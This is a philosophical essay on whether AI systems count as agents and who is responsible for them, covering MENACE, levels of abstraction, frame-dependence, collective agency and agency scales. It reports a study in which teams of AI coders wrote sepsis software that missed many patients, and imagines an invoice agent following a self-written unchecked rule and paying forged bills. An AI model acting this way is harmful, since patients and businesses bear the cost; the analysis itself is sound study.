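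After the game, the operator adjusts every box the machine used. If the machine lost, the operator throws away the bead drawn from each box. After a draw, the operator returns each bead with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more. Michie (1963) reasoned that the later a choice comes in a game, the more it probably contributed to the result.

Suppose the box for the empty board starts with four beads for each of the three openings: centre, corner and side. The chance of opening in the centre is 4 in 12, or 33 percent. If the machine opens there and wins, the box has 7 centre beads out of 15, and the chance rises to 47 percent. If it loses, the box has 3 out of 11, and the chance falls to 27 percent. Floridi writes that after enough games, the machine no longer makes losing moves.

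Whether this machine is an agent depends on how much of it one observes.

| Level | What one observes | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | The board after each move, and the result | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tournament | The same, over many games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System | Also the boxes, the beads and the operator's instructions | Yes | Yes | No | No |

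A spectator at one game can't tell that the machine ever plays differently. Over a tournament, its results improve, and ordinary statistics would show that its way of choosing moves has changed. The system level removes that change. Write *b* for the position on the board and *m* for the contents of all the boxes. Then

P(move | *b*, *m*) = beads for that move in the box for *b* / all beads in that box

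This rule is the same in the first game and the thousandth. The games change *m*, but at this level *m* is part of the machine's state, not the rule. The tournament spectator can't see *m*, finds that the chance of a centre opening has risen from 33 to 47 percent, and concludes that the rule has changed, although both observers are describing the same beads.

For Floridi, MENACE, which stores what it has learned as beads in its boxes, stops being adaptable once the observer can see inside them. This fits badly with Floridi's remark that adaptability may follow from the other two criteria if a system stores its transition rules in its internal state and the observer can see them there. Apparently one has to decide whether the beads are a rule or a state, and the definition doesn't say how.

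Floridi extends the result to software that learns. A customer sees her email filter adapt to her preferences, so it is an agent at her level. It is not an agent at the level of someone who can read its code and sees it follow fixed instructions for updating its records. Most companies keep their code from their customers, so Floridi considers the customer's level appropriate for most modern software.

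### What the designer knows

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) used the same method in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* but reached a less favorable conclusion. They called the user's view LoA1 and the designer's view LoA2 (Floridi uses these labels for other levels). They asked whether software that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does.

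They answered by considering the table that controls the software. You can think of it as Russell and Norvig's table of percepts and actions. The table may be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable.

A program with an unmodifiable table can still appear to learn. Suppose someone writes a noughts-and-crosses table with separate entries for each game in a tournament, so that the program plays carelessly in the first fifty games and perfectly afterwards. A spectator would see much the same improvement as with MENACE, but the designer would know that every move, including the early blunders, was in the table from the start. Grodzinsky and colleagues hold that the designer's view distinguishes such a program from a human being. They conclude that the program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

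A modifiable table presumably lets the program change some entries within limits the designer has set. MENACE would be a fair example, since play alters the beads but not the legal moves or the procedure for adding beads. A fully modifiable table has no such limits. Grodzinsky and colleagues suppose that a program with such a table is capable of learning\* and intentionality\* (the asterisks are theirs) and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. They maintain that even then the designer keeps "strong moral responsibility".

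Weakening "full" to "strong" seems to let others share the responsibility, but not take it over. A natural defence of this position is that the designer wrote the first version of the table, decided that the program could rewrite it, and released the program. Those decisions remain the designer's however much the table changes afterwards. If nobody could have predicted the result, as a designer might argue, that was a good reason not to release the program.

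In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi separates responsibility from accountability, using the example of parents whose adult son turns out to be a serial killer. People may blame the parents for how he turned out, but he is the one who goes to prison. Engineers are likewise responsible for what they design, even if they may not be accountable for what it does. Both sides therefore leave the designer with some responsibility, and disagree mainly about whether the machine can also be a moral agent. The comparison with parents probably understates the designer's part, because designers, unlike parents, can decide whether what they make will be able to learn and can recall it when something goes wrong.

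### Three versions of build C

None of this work was about language models, so the discussion below applies the scheme to a new case. It considers three versions of build C, which differ in what can change after release.

In the simplest version, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) stay fixed, and the harness deletes the history after each run. If the clerk sends a notice that "approve" and "reject" have changed places, an onlooker may see the system adapt for the rest of the run. At the designer's level, the text has changed but the rule for turning text into requests has not, so the history has the same role as the beads in MENACE. This version has an unmodifiable table, so its designer is fully responsible for it under the 2008 argument.

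In the next version, the model writes notes to a file after each batch, and the harness adds the file to the text the model reads next time. After the clerk twice approves a small invoice with no order number, the model writes that invoices under £100 don't need an order number. A month later, it pays eleven such invoices, two of them fake. The weights haven't changed, but the system has followed a rule it wrote. It seems more natural to count the notes as part of the table than as more input to a table that is still unmodifiable, because they last from month to month and the system wrote them.

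The designer did not write the note about small invoices, but let the model make its own rules without anyone checking them. If the designer keeps strong responsibility when the whole table can change, the same should be true here. Anyone can also open the file and read the note, though they would have to guess how strictly the model will follow it.

In the last version, the harness retrains the model every night on the clerk's corrections. Any weight may change, so within a few months the company is using a model that nobody tested before release. Even this table is not fully modifiable, because the retraining program, the list of tools and any limit on payments stay as engineers wrote them. The engineers also keep a good deal of control over the retrained model, though they have never seen it, because they decide which corrections to use, how far the weights can move in one night, and whether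 to keep an older copy as a backup.

| Version of build C | What can change between runs | Does it look adaptable over several months? | Closest kind of table | Designer's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, no memory | Nothing | No | Unmodifiable | Full |
| Fixed weights, own notes | The notes | Yes | Modifiable | At least strong |
| Retrained every night | The weights | Yes | Nearly fully modifiable | Strong |

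Build C has more than one designer, which makes the scheme harder to apply. One company trained the model, another may have written the harness, and the finance department wrote the instruction. Each has part of the designer's view. For example, the company that trained the model may not know that the memory file exists, because the file belongs to the harness.

### A table nobody can read

Anyone who opens a MENACE matchbox can count the beads and work out the chance of each move. Michie thought a machine of this type would work if the choices it could face were few enough to list individually. A language model faces far too many to list. For example, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible texts of only ten tokens.

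The system's weights are also hard to interpret. *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma*, a 2020 essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, explains that a deep-learning system's main logic is in its trained middle layers, not in the code that people wrote, and that those layers quickly become difficult or impossible to analyse. Grodzinsky and colleagues had such systems in mind, since their paper lists "neural nets" among its keywords. Their argument gives the designer a privileged view of the system, but this opacity raises the question of how much of that view remains.

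Floridi's definition of an observable requires a statement of the feature that the variable represents. An engineer can print out every weight in build C's model and correctly describe each one as the strength of a particular connection. That is a very detailed level of abstraction, but none of its observables is about invoices. An engineer investigating a wrong payment would want observables such as "treats two equal amounts as duplicates", which the printout doesn't supply.

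The engineer still knows some things that the clerk doesn't, such as whether the weights can change after release. She can also run the model on any letter and get the exact probability of each possible next token. But she doesn't know how it will treat letters she hasn't tried. To predict that, she has to test it many times and look for patterns, which puts her in the same position as the spectator at the tournament.

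The claim that a system with an unmodifiable table isn't a moral agent still holds, because it requires the designer to know only that the table is fixed. The claim that the designer is fully responsible is harder to defend. If a programmer writes a rule to pay small invoices unchecked, a resulting mistaken payment is plainly the programmer's fault. The engineers seem less to blame for such a payment if the same tendency arose in training and no reasonable test would have revealed it. They are still to blame if they sold the system for a job in which such mistakes were likely and nobody would catch them.

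Floridi makes a similar point about credit. He argues that the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, were "only indirectly responsible" for its win because it had learned from so many games that they couldn't explain its play in chess terms. Their indirect responsibility can still be considerable, since they set out to build a machine that would win.

Trained networks also weaken Floridi's contrast between customers who can read the code and those who can't. When a company publishes a model's weights, its customers can confirm that the weights stay fixed, but neither they nor the company can read from the weights why the model pays an invoice.

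### Are the criteria too easy to meet?

Floridi's own examples suggest that very simple things can meet the three criteria. In *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, a swinging pendulum is autonomous if the observer leaves out gravity and air resistance. It becomes adaptable when the observer includes air resistance, and interactive when the observer also includes its whistling sound. Floridi doesn't draw the conclusion, but a whistling pendulum then seems to meet all three criteria. One could sensibly answer that nobody who includes air resistance has a good reason to leave out gravity, but this relies on a standard for choosing observables, which the three criteria don't contain.

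For Floridi, an agent is a moral agent if it can also act in ways that cause moral good or evil. In his example, an observer watches two carers, H and W, through a hospital's security camera. Both respond to patients, make changes without prompting and revise their methods after successes and failures. H kills a patient and W cures one. One is human and the other is software, but the observer can't tell which is which. Floridi concludes that anyone who accepts the human as a moral agent should accept the software too.

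Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, reply that this confuses behaviour with action. All behaviour has causes, but an action also has reasons, which come from the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, a person drinks a glass of milk because she thinks it will quench her thirst. A system that screens job applicants may treat some of them unjustly without understanding justice or harm. They accept that such systems play a moral role, but deny that this makes the systems moral agents, except as a figure of speech.

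Floridi had already answered an objection of this kind, calling mental states a "nice but unnecessary condition". Nobody can be sure of another's intentions, so a method that uses only what people can observe is more reliable. Floridi adds that being the source of a moral action differs from deserving praise or blame for it. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost walker is the source of something good, even though the dog treats the search as a game.

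The point about access doesn't show that intentions have no bearing on moral agency. People can't observe one another's intentions directly, but they infer them from evidence, and they treat a nurse who gave the wrong drug on purpose very differently from one who misread a label. The dog example is a better argument, although it mostly shows that "moral agent" can mean something as modest as "source of good or harm". If Floridi means no more than that, much of the dispute with Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri is about how to use the term.

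Brey (2014) recommends calling artefacts moral factors rather than moral agents. In Brey's "structural ethics", a moral factor is anything in a network of people and things that has moral implications. Build C would be a moral factor when it pays a forger, as would the company's approval rule and perhaps the clerk's heavy workload. An investigator can then trace the harm through the software without first deciding whether it is an agent.

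### Should moral agency depend on the description?

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri also object to making moral agency depend on the chosen level. Suppose the version of build C that retrains itself every night wrongly reports a small supplier for fraud and ruins its business. By the reasoning Floridi applies to the email filter, build C is an agent for the clerk, who can't see its code, but not for an engineer who can. If the vendor published the code, build C could stop being a moral agent for the clerk too, even though neither the program nor the harm to the supplier would have changed.

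Defenders of the method reply that choosing a level is not a matter of taste. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, defend levels as a matter of epistemology, or how people come to know a system. People choose a level for a purpose, and others can ask whether it suits that purpose. Floridi gives the example of a child who plays with his father's shoes as if they were ships. Describing the shoes as ships suits the game, where only shape matters, but would be useless to anyone trying to reach America. Choosing to describe water by its chemical composition also doesn't make it a matter of opinion that water is H₂O. People can compare levels by how informative they are and how well they explain the system and fit the data.

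Choosing the level of description to suit a purpose answers the objection that any classification is acceptable, and it works well when the purpose is practical. A clerk deciding whether to recheck last month's approvals should treat the retrained build C as adaptable. An engineer repairing the retraining program needs the level of description at which the program's updating rule is fixed.

The reply is less convincing when the purpose is to decide who did wrong. Leaving out known facts about how the system works then seems hard to justify. This favours the designer's level, at which Floridi's learning software is not an agent. Floridi warns against this step because, if a detailed enough account of a system's workings showed that it was not a moral agent, neuroscience might one day show the same about human beings.

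The warning is a good objection to denying moral agency merely because one can explain the behaviour, but a weaker objection to the claim that designers remain responsible. A neuroscientist who could explain every decision a person makes would still not have designed that person or put them to work. The engineers are responsible for build C because they designed it and put it to work, as well as because of what they can see inside it.

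A vendor's secrecy is also a poor reason to choose the customer's level after something has gone wrong. Floridi considers that level appropriate for everyday software because customers can't see the code. But an investigator who wanted to know why the supplier lost its business would ask for the code, the corrections the system had learned from, and the older copies of the model.

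## Whether agency is a fact about the system or about its description

Floridi and Sanders wanted people to say what they are observing before they call a system an agent. Abel and colleagues go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making four arbitrary choices, which together they call a reference frame. If they are right, the question of whether build C is an agent has no answer until somebody supplies a frame, just as a train passenger's speed depends on whether it is measured from the carriage or the platform.

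### The argument from four choices

Abel and colleagues start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, which are that a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts to pursue it. They then try to show that an observer has to decide something before checking any of these conditions.

Their first premise concerns the boundary between a system and its surroundings. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick. An observer could count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Software has the same problem, since the boundary of a learning program that contains a neural network could enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. The choice matters because the program's best policy can change with the boundary.

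The second premise is about the source of action. We could say that a wall performs the action of falling when a wrecking ball knocks it over, although the energy came from the ball and its operator. Kenton and colleagues' causal test can help locate the source, but the result depends on which variables the modeller included.

The third premise is that any behaviour fits some goal, so an observer needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from silly ones. The observer might prefer simple goals, for example, or follow Dennett and ask whether it is useful to assume a goal.

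For adaptation, they consider a policy that maps each situation to an action. One observer could call it adaptive because its actions vary with the situation, while another could call it fixed because it always responds to the same situation in the same way. Agency requires all four conditions, and each depends on the frame, so they conclude that agency does too.

They describe this as a purely philosophical argument. They give no formal proof and no mathematical definition of a frame, and they leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

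The argument has some gaps. Its conclusion covers any measurement of any system's agency, but its premises are narrower. For the source of action, for instance, the premise is only that two plausible sets of variables give different answers in some cases. The last step is also incomplete, because a system's agency need not vary with the frame just because each condition does. Suppose every frame that gives a rock a goal also makes it unadaptive, and every frame that makes it adaptive leaves it without a goal. Both conditions then vary with the frame, but the rock is never an agent. To show that a system's agency varies, one has to find a frame in which it meets all four conditions and another in which it fails at least one. That is easy enough for a thermostat or build C, but it would be much harder for a rock or a person.

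### Does needing a choice make the choice arbitrary?

"Arbitrary" could mean that the system doesn't determine the choice, or that there is no good reason to prefer one option to another. The four premises support the first meaning, but the second doesn't follow from it. Someone could draw a boundary around build C's language model and the office kettle. Boiling the kettle never changes a payment, though, so the boundary doesn't help predict anything. This lack of effect is a fact about the model and the kettle, and it gives everyone the same reason to reject the boundary.

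Abel and colleagues partly accept this. They speak of "plausible" boundaries and suggest that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain. If one can, "arbitrary" is probably too strong a word for what they have shown.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to several explicit choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look, but denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect". It compares systems under matched choices. Under this rule, a software vendor that counted its own engineers as part of its product when claiming that the product adapts would also have to count a rival's engineers as part of the rival's product.

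Even when there are good reasons for choosing a frame, more than one may remain acceptable. Physics has a rule for converting a train passenger's speed measured from the platform into the speed measured from the carriage, so two observers who use different frames can check that they agree about the motion. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency.

Some researchers reject the first premise instead. Barandiaran and colleagues designed their conditions so that no observer would have to draw the boundary, since a living cell, for example, builds its own membrane. *A Matter of Time* (2026) also grounds agency in a system's own organisation. Abel and colleagues suggest that a boundary could be a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates a system from its surroundings. *A Matter of Time* treats such blankets as redescriptions of an organisation that is already there.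 This is a good reply about cells, because a line through the middle of one misrepresents which processes keep each other going. It doesn't help with build C, which neither makes nor repairs a boundary.

### An attempt to measure agency from the inside

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that frame-dependence makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", so that it could no longer be an objective feature of anything. They make this objection in a two-sentence footnote, so their case depends largely on whether the alternative they develop in the rest of the paper avoids the problem.

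One proposal is to examine how a system processes information, because behaviour alone can mislead. For example, the best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards. Under this proposal, systems fall into three classes. In the equations below, I is the input at time t, R is the response and ε is random noise.

**Class I** systems react and have no memory:

R(t) = α(t) · I(t) + ε(t)

The factor α scales the input. It may drift over time, but it never depends on the input. Simple reflexes belong here.

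**Class II** systems keep an internal state, so earlier inputs can affect the response, but the rule T that transforms the input stays fixed:

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

**Class III** systems change the rule itself in light of their own past responses:

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though a system may be in Class III and still not be an agent.

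They illustrated the classes by simulating a thermostatic switch, a memristor, and a memristor with an added mechanism that slowly adjusts its sensitivity to match its recent activity. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already received. They fed each device an oscillating signal and plotted output against input. The switch produced two fixed lines, which indicates no memory. The ordinary memristor traced the same loop repeatedly, so it had memory but a fixed rule. The self-adjusting memristor's loop drifted as its sensitivity changed.

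These simulations show that the measurements can distinguish the three devices, but not that agents are in Class III, because the researchers built each device to fit its class and tested no animal or language model. The simulated thermostat's switch also flips on a timer regardless of the input, unlike an ordinary thermostat's, which responds to the temperature. The paper lists classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although bang-bang control is another name for on/off control.

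A more serious problem is that the line between the second and third classes seems to need a frame. As with the beads in MENACE, the matchbox machine, an observer has to decide what is a rule and what is a state. If the third device's sensitivity counts as part of its state, the device follows one fixed rule and drops into Class II. The same move works for any Class III system. Ignoring the noise, one can treat the current rule T as the state and write

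(T, I) → (T[I], G(T, T[I]))

where the left side gives the present state and input, and the right side gives the response and the next state. Nothing in that mapping changes over time. Kagan and colleagues make a similar move themselves when they place the ordinary memristor in Class II. Its resistance keeps changing, but they count the change as a change of state because the underlying law stays the same.

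We can also classify Build C in two ways. If its history counts as part of its state, it is in Class II and can't be an agent. If the history counts as part of the rule, it is in Class III and might be one.

Kagan and colleagues could answer that the third device adjusts its sensitivity much more slowly than it changes state, and that this difference in speed is physical. That is true, but their definition doesn't include speed, and adding it would require specifying how much slower the adjustment must be.

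Their footnote also confuses depending on a reference point with not being objective. The passenger's speed relative to the platform depends on a reference point and is still objective. Frame-dependence does mean that agency isn't a property a system has by itself, and anyone who wants it to be one has reason to object.

### Where build C ends

Of the four choices, the boundary probably causes the most trouble with current systems. Build C has at least four plausible boundaries, and whether it counts as an agent depends on which one is used.

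Several engineering guides, including *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), exclude the first candidate, the language model alone, because it needs a harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) states that "a raw model is not an agent." However, the model comes close to being an agent in the reinforcement-learning sense, where an agent is just a policy.

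*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) attributes some of the confusion about what an agent is to people often conflating two levels. At the functional level, an agent is a goal-directed loop that observes, acts and adapts. At the implementation level, an agent built on a language model is the model coupled with a harness. The distinction explains why one author can define agents without mentioning software while another lists software components. It doesn't determine how much of a deployment to include in the agent.

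The table returns to the printing firm's letter with no order number.

| Boundary | What it can do about the letter | What it retains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Write a request for an email when the harness calls it | Nothing between calls | A policy, but not an agent for the engineering guides |
| The model with its harness | Send the email, wait for the reply and pay | The histories the harness has saved | An agent |
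| One run | The same, under one instruction | Its own history, until the final report | An agent that lasts about two days |
| The whole deployment, including the clerk and the engineers | The same, and also rewrite the software | Whatever the files and the people retain | An agent, but so are the deployments of builds A and B |

The difference between the second and third rows can cost money. Suppose the operator starts two runs on the same morning, one to answer the printer's letters and one to clear overdue orders. Both look up order 5518 before either has paid it, and then both pay. If each run is an agent, two agents each paid a valid bill once, but if the agent is the model with its harness, one agent paid the same bill twice. The events are the same under both descriptions, but a tester who examines each run separately will find nothing wrong with either.

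Even one run has an uncertain boundary. Build C does no computing while it waits two days for the printer's reply, and it may resume on a different server or with a different model. Philosophers ask a similar question about which part of such a system, if any, could have a mind. That question is more demanding than whether something is an agent, but many of the candidates are the same.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that the hardware is a poor candidate because one processor may serve many conversations at once, and one conversation may pass through several data centres. They prefer the "virtual instance", which is one model taking part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, instead ties the entity to a memory thread, which can survive a change of model.

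Beckmann and Butlin think a change of model makes a new mind. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results that only that model can use, so a replacement has to reread the text and compute its own. They cite an experiment in which Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". Researchers found internal signs of the word "rabbit" before Claude began the line. A second model that took over after the line's opening words, "His hunger", would receive those words but not the plan to end with "rabbit", and might finish with "habit".

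If the harness switched build C to a cheaper model while the printer was writing back, the new model would find the question, the reply and both orders in the history and could finish the job. For this purpose, then, the thread seems to be the better unit. The switch would matter more if the first model had a plan for the payment that it hadn't written down.

### The character as the agent

Another view is that the agent is a character the model plays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A user then interacts with something "roughly like a character in an LLM-generated story". On this view, the agent in build C would be the careful accounts assistant, and the model would be something like its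 author.

A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests that such characters are more than impressions in a reader's mind. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B, a model with public weights, had drifted into speaking as a conscious being. They edited only the intermediate results that the model had stored for its own earlier replies, shifting them by about 15 percent along a direction associated with the ordinary assistant. They then asked "who are you?" ten times in each condition. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. The transcript was identical in both conditions, so the difference must have come from the stored results. Beckmann and Butlin call the finding preliminary, and it concerns one model and one kind of conversation.

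The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting character a user seems to talk with is an illusion. Each step in a conversation is a separate event, perhaps in a different data centre, and he argues that only the transcript connects the steps. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that the character is located in the exchange between user and model, so the number of machines involved doesn't matter. They count the character as real if attributing beliefs and desires to it is the most efficient way to predict the conversation.

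That standard can also count against attributing a mind to a character. Keeling and Street imagine two people playing Dungeons & Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a bard. Anyone could predict much of the game from what the queen and the bard want, but the two players' minds alone give a simpler and more robust explanation, so the characters have no minds of their own. Keeling and Street deny that the model relates to its character as a player does. Their case is weaker for build C, because it spends most of a run exchanging text with tools, which leaves less conversation for a character to emerge from.

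Some engineers deny that a character is an agent. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, states that a "persona is a role rather than an agent". In this system, several agents can adopt the same persona. Each has a copy it can edit, but only a person can publish changes to the shared original.

Suppose the company runs build C in three offices with the same model and persona. *L3M* would count three agents. Beckmann and Butlin leave open a view on which all of a model's activity under the same persona belongs to one mind, and on that view there would be at most one agent. Counting three would be more useful to the finance manager, because each office has its own mailbox and budget.

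### When several agents make one

Widening the boundary raises the question of when a group of agents is itself an agent. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) frame this in terms of two causal models, a detailed one with many parts and a simpler one in which the group appears as a single agent. Their test provides something like the conversion rule that Abel and colleagues lack.

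A modeller first specifies two translations. One, τ, turns the values of the detailed variables V into values of the simpler variables V\*. The other, ω, turns changes to the detailed model into changes to the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every change y that ω covers,

P(τ(V) after y) = P(V\* after ω(y))

The left side gives the probabilities obtained by making the change in the detailed model and then summarising the outcome. The right side gives those obtained by translating the change and predicting the outcome with the simple model. The two must be equal. In a strong abstraction, every possible change to the simple model must also correspond to some change in the detailed one.

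Their main example is the actor-critic system, in which an actor chooses actions that a critic rates. Kenton and colleagues had accepted a two-agent and a one-agent model of it without proving that the two fit together. Suppose a reward arrives with probability 0.2 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, and action 1 does so with probability 0.8. A critic that predicts as well as possible will rate the actions

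q(0) = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41

q(1) = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76

The actor maximises only the critic's rating, so it takes action 1. A single agent that maximised the reward would do the same. If action 1's chance of reaching state 1 falls to 0.1, the critic's rating of action 1 falls to 0.27, and both the actor and the single agent switch to action 0. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models predict the same action whatever these probabilities are. The proof assumes that the critic adjusts perfectly. If the critic took a week to update its rating, the actor would keep choosing action 1 that week, and the one-agent model would predict the wrong action.

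A shared goal isn't enough to make two systems one agent. Suppose the clerk and build C can each record payments in an old ledger or a new one. The records are worth 1 to the company if both use the old ledger, 2 if both use the new one, and 0 if they differ. If each only makes the best response to what the other is doing, they may stay with the old ledger forever, because switching alone would reduce the value to 0. A single agent in charge of both would choose the new ledger. By this test the pair is not a collective agent, although Kenton and colleagues' procedure would treat it as one. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the pair would pass if each correctly assumed, when choosing, that the other would adapt.

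They also prove that some groups can't be non-trivial agents, meaning agents whose policy changes in at least some circumstances. This holds in a strong abstraction when none of the parts changes its policy in response to changes elsewhere, and when the translation keeps every distinction among the inputs that the group's behaviour depends on. A thousand copies of build A, each following its script whatever happens, therefore don't form an agent.

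The condition about inputs excludes summaries that make a change in the inputs look like a change in the system. Suppose build A receives 90 correct standard forms and 10 letters one month, and 40 correct forms and 60 letters the next. Both times, it pays the forms and sets the letters aside. If a summary records both forms and letters only as "invoices", build A pays 90 percent of them in the first month and 40 percent in the second, so it seems to have become stricter even though its script is the same.

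Researchers used a simulation to test how well a country can be treated as an agent. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in total voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels as if each country were a single agent with its own preferences. They compared the errors with those from assuming that nothing would change. When each country adopted the median vote, treating it as an agent cut the error by 88.6 percent. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, treating the country as an agent increased the error by 9.3 percent.

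The random case is a little puzzling, because in any one vote the country acts exactly as one person would. It does badly because which person it acts like keeps changing, so the country has no stable set of preferences.

Someone still has to choose the detailed model that the test starts from, so the test doesn't remove frames from the debate. But people who describe a system at two levels can use it to check whether their descriptions are compatible, and sometimes one description will turn out to be wrong.

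### Teams that act less safely than one agent

Whether we treat a team or one of its members as the agent has practical consequences. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same tasks. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, and every member ran on the same model as the single agent. The study covered five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

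In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that was fatal in this exercise if missed. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating even 27 people brings the average to

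(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' software detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

A model's gap on one task was a poor predictor of its gap on another. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was 3 points, and the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17.

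Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own modules, so the teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or fix it when they did. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and attempted fixes, the difference shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation worked less well for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. A language model classified the behaviours with access to each run's final result, which could have biased its classifications.

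The experiment that reorganised the team is better evidence that the team matters as a unit. The project manager wrote a safety specification and made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the single agent's level of safety with every model. The underlying model was the same before and after, so testing that model alone could not have revealed the difference.

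The team is therefore the right unit for a safety test, but that doesn't make it an agent. If anything, the original teams failed because no part of them looked after the whole, and the reorganised ones behaved more like a single agent. One could instead describe an original team as an agent that puts a lower value on patients' lives. A researcher could check that description with Jørgensen and colleagues' test by changing the cost of treatment and seeing whether the team's decisions shift as such an agent's would.

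The company would face the same question if it split build C into one agent that reads letters, one that matches them to orders and one that pays. Each agent might pass its own tests even though none of them checks whether two letters are requests for the same money. A tester would discover this gap only by sending both letters through all three agents.

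## Whether being an agent is a matter of degree

An engineer could turn build B into build C through small changes. She could let the model decide whether to look up an order, then let it choose among several tools, then let it make another request after reading a result, and finally delete what remains of the script. By Anthropic's definition, B is a workflow and C is an agent, but no single change seems important enough to explain the difference.

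In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) quotes a post by the computer scientist Andrew Ng about the "gray zone" between systems that are clearly agents and those that clearly aren't. Ng places a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps in the first group, and prompting a model once in the second. Many systems fall in between, so some researchers now ask how much of an agent a system is.

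### The first scales

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoided a yes-or-no definition because different fields use "agency" in so many ways that any such definition would invite confusion. They also wanted to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They listed four characteristics and held that a system has more agency the more of them it has, especially in combination:

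- underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal without instructions on how to do it;
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a person in between;
- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

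Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, read the papers, follow up the bibliographies and write the document. A more agentic system needs only the topic. This saves the user work, but the user may no longer be able to decide which papers are relevant.

Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, the OpenAI white paper behind Whitt's "agenticity", saw "no clear line" between agents and systems like GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They preferred to speak of a system's agenticness, which has four components:

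- goal complexity: how hard the system's goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals it can achieve. Answering questions about law and programming scores higher than sorting the questions by subject;
- environmental complexity: how complicated the settings are in which it can succeed. A program that plays every board game well scores higher than one that plays only chess;
- adaptability: how well it copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff score higher than a system that follows fixed rules;
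- independent execution: how far it can reliably achieve its goals with little human intervention. A car that drives itself in some conditions scores higher than an ordinary car.

The word "reliably" causes the same problem as in Feng and colleagues' test of autonomy, where a system that acts unsupervised but often fails gets a low score. An assistant would score low, for example, if it kept buying expensive plane tickets to Japan when users outside Japan asked for supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, a mistake Shavit and colleagues imagine.

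### Adding the size of the effect

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions, including autonomy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control, and they adapted its levels from a scale for self-driving cars. Goal complexity ranges from directly pursuing a single goal to generating one's own goals. Generality ranges from one task, such as a single game, to everything a human mind can do.

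Their remaining dimension, efficacy, is the ability to perceive an environment and change it. The score depends on how much control the system has and how much the environment matters to people. A system with limited control scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it can affect the outside world only through people, and 3 if it acts on physical objects. With comprehensive control, the scores for the same three cases are 3, 4 and 5.

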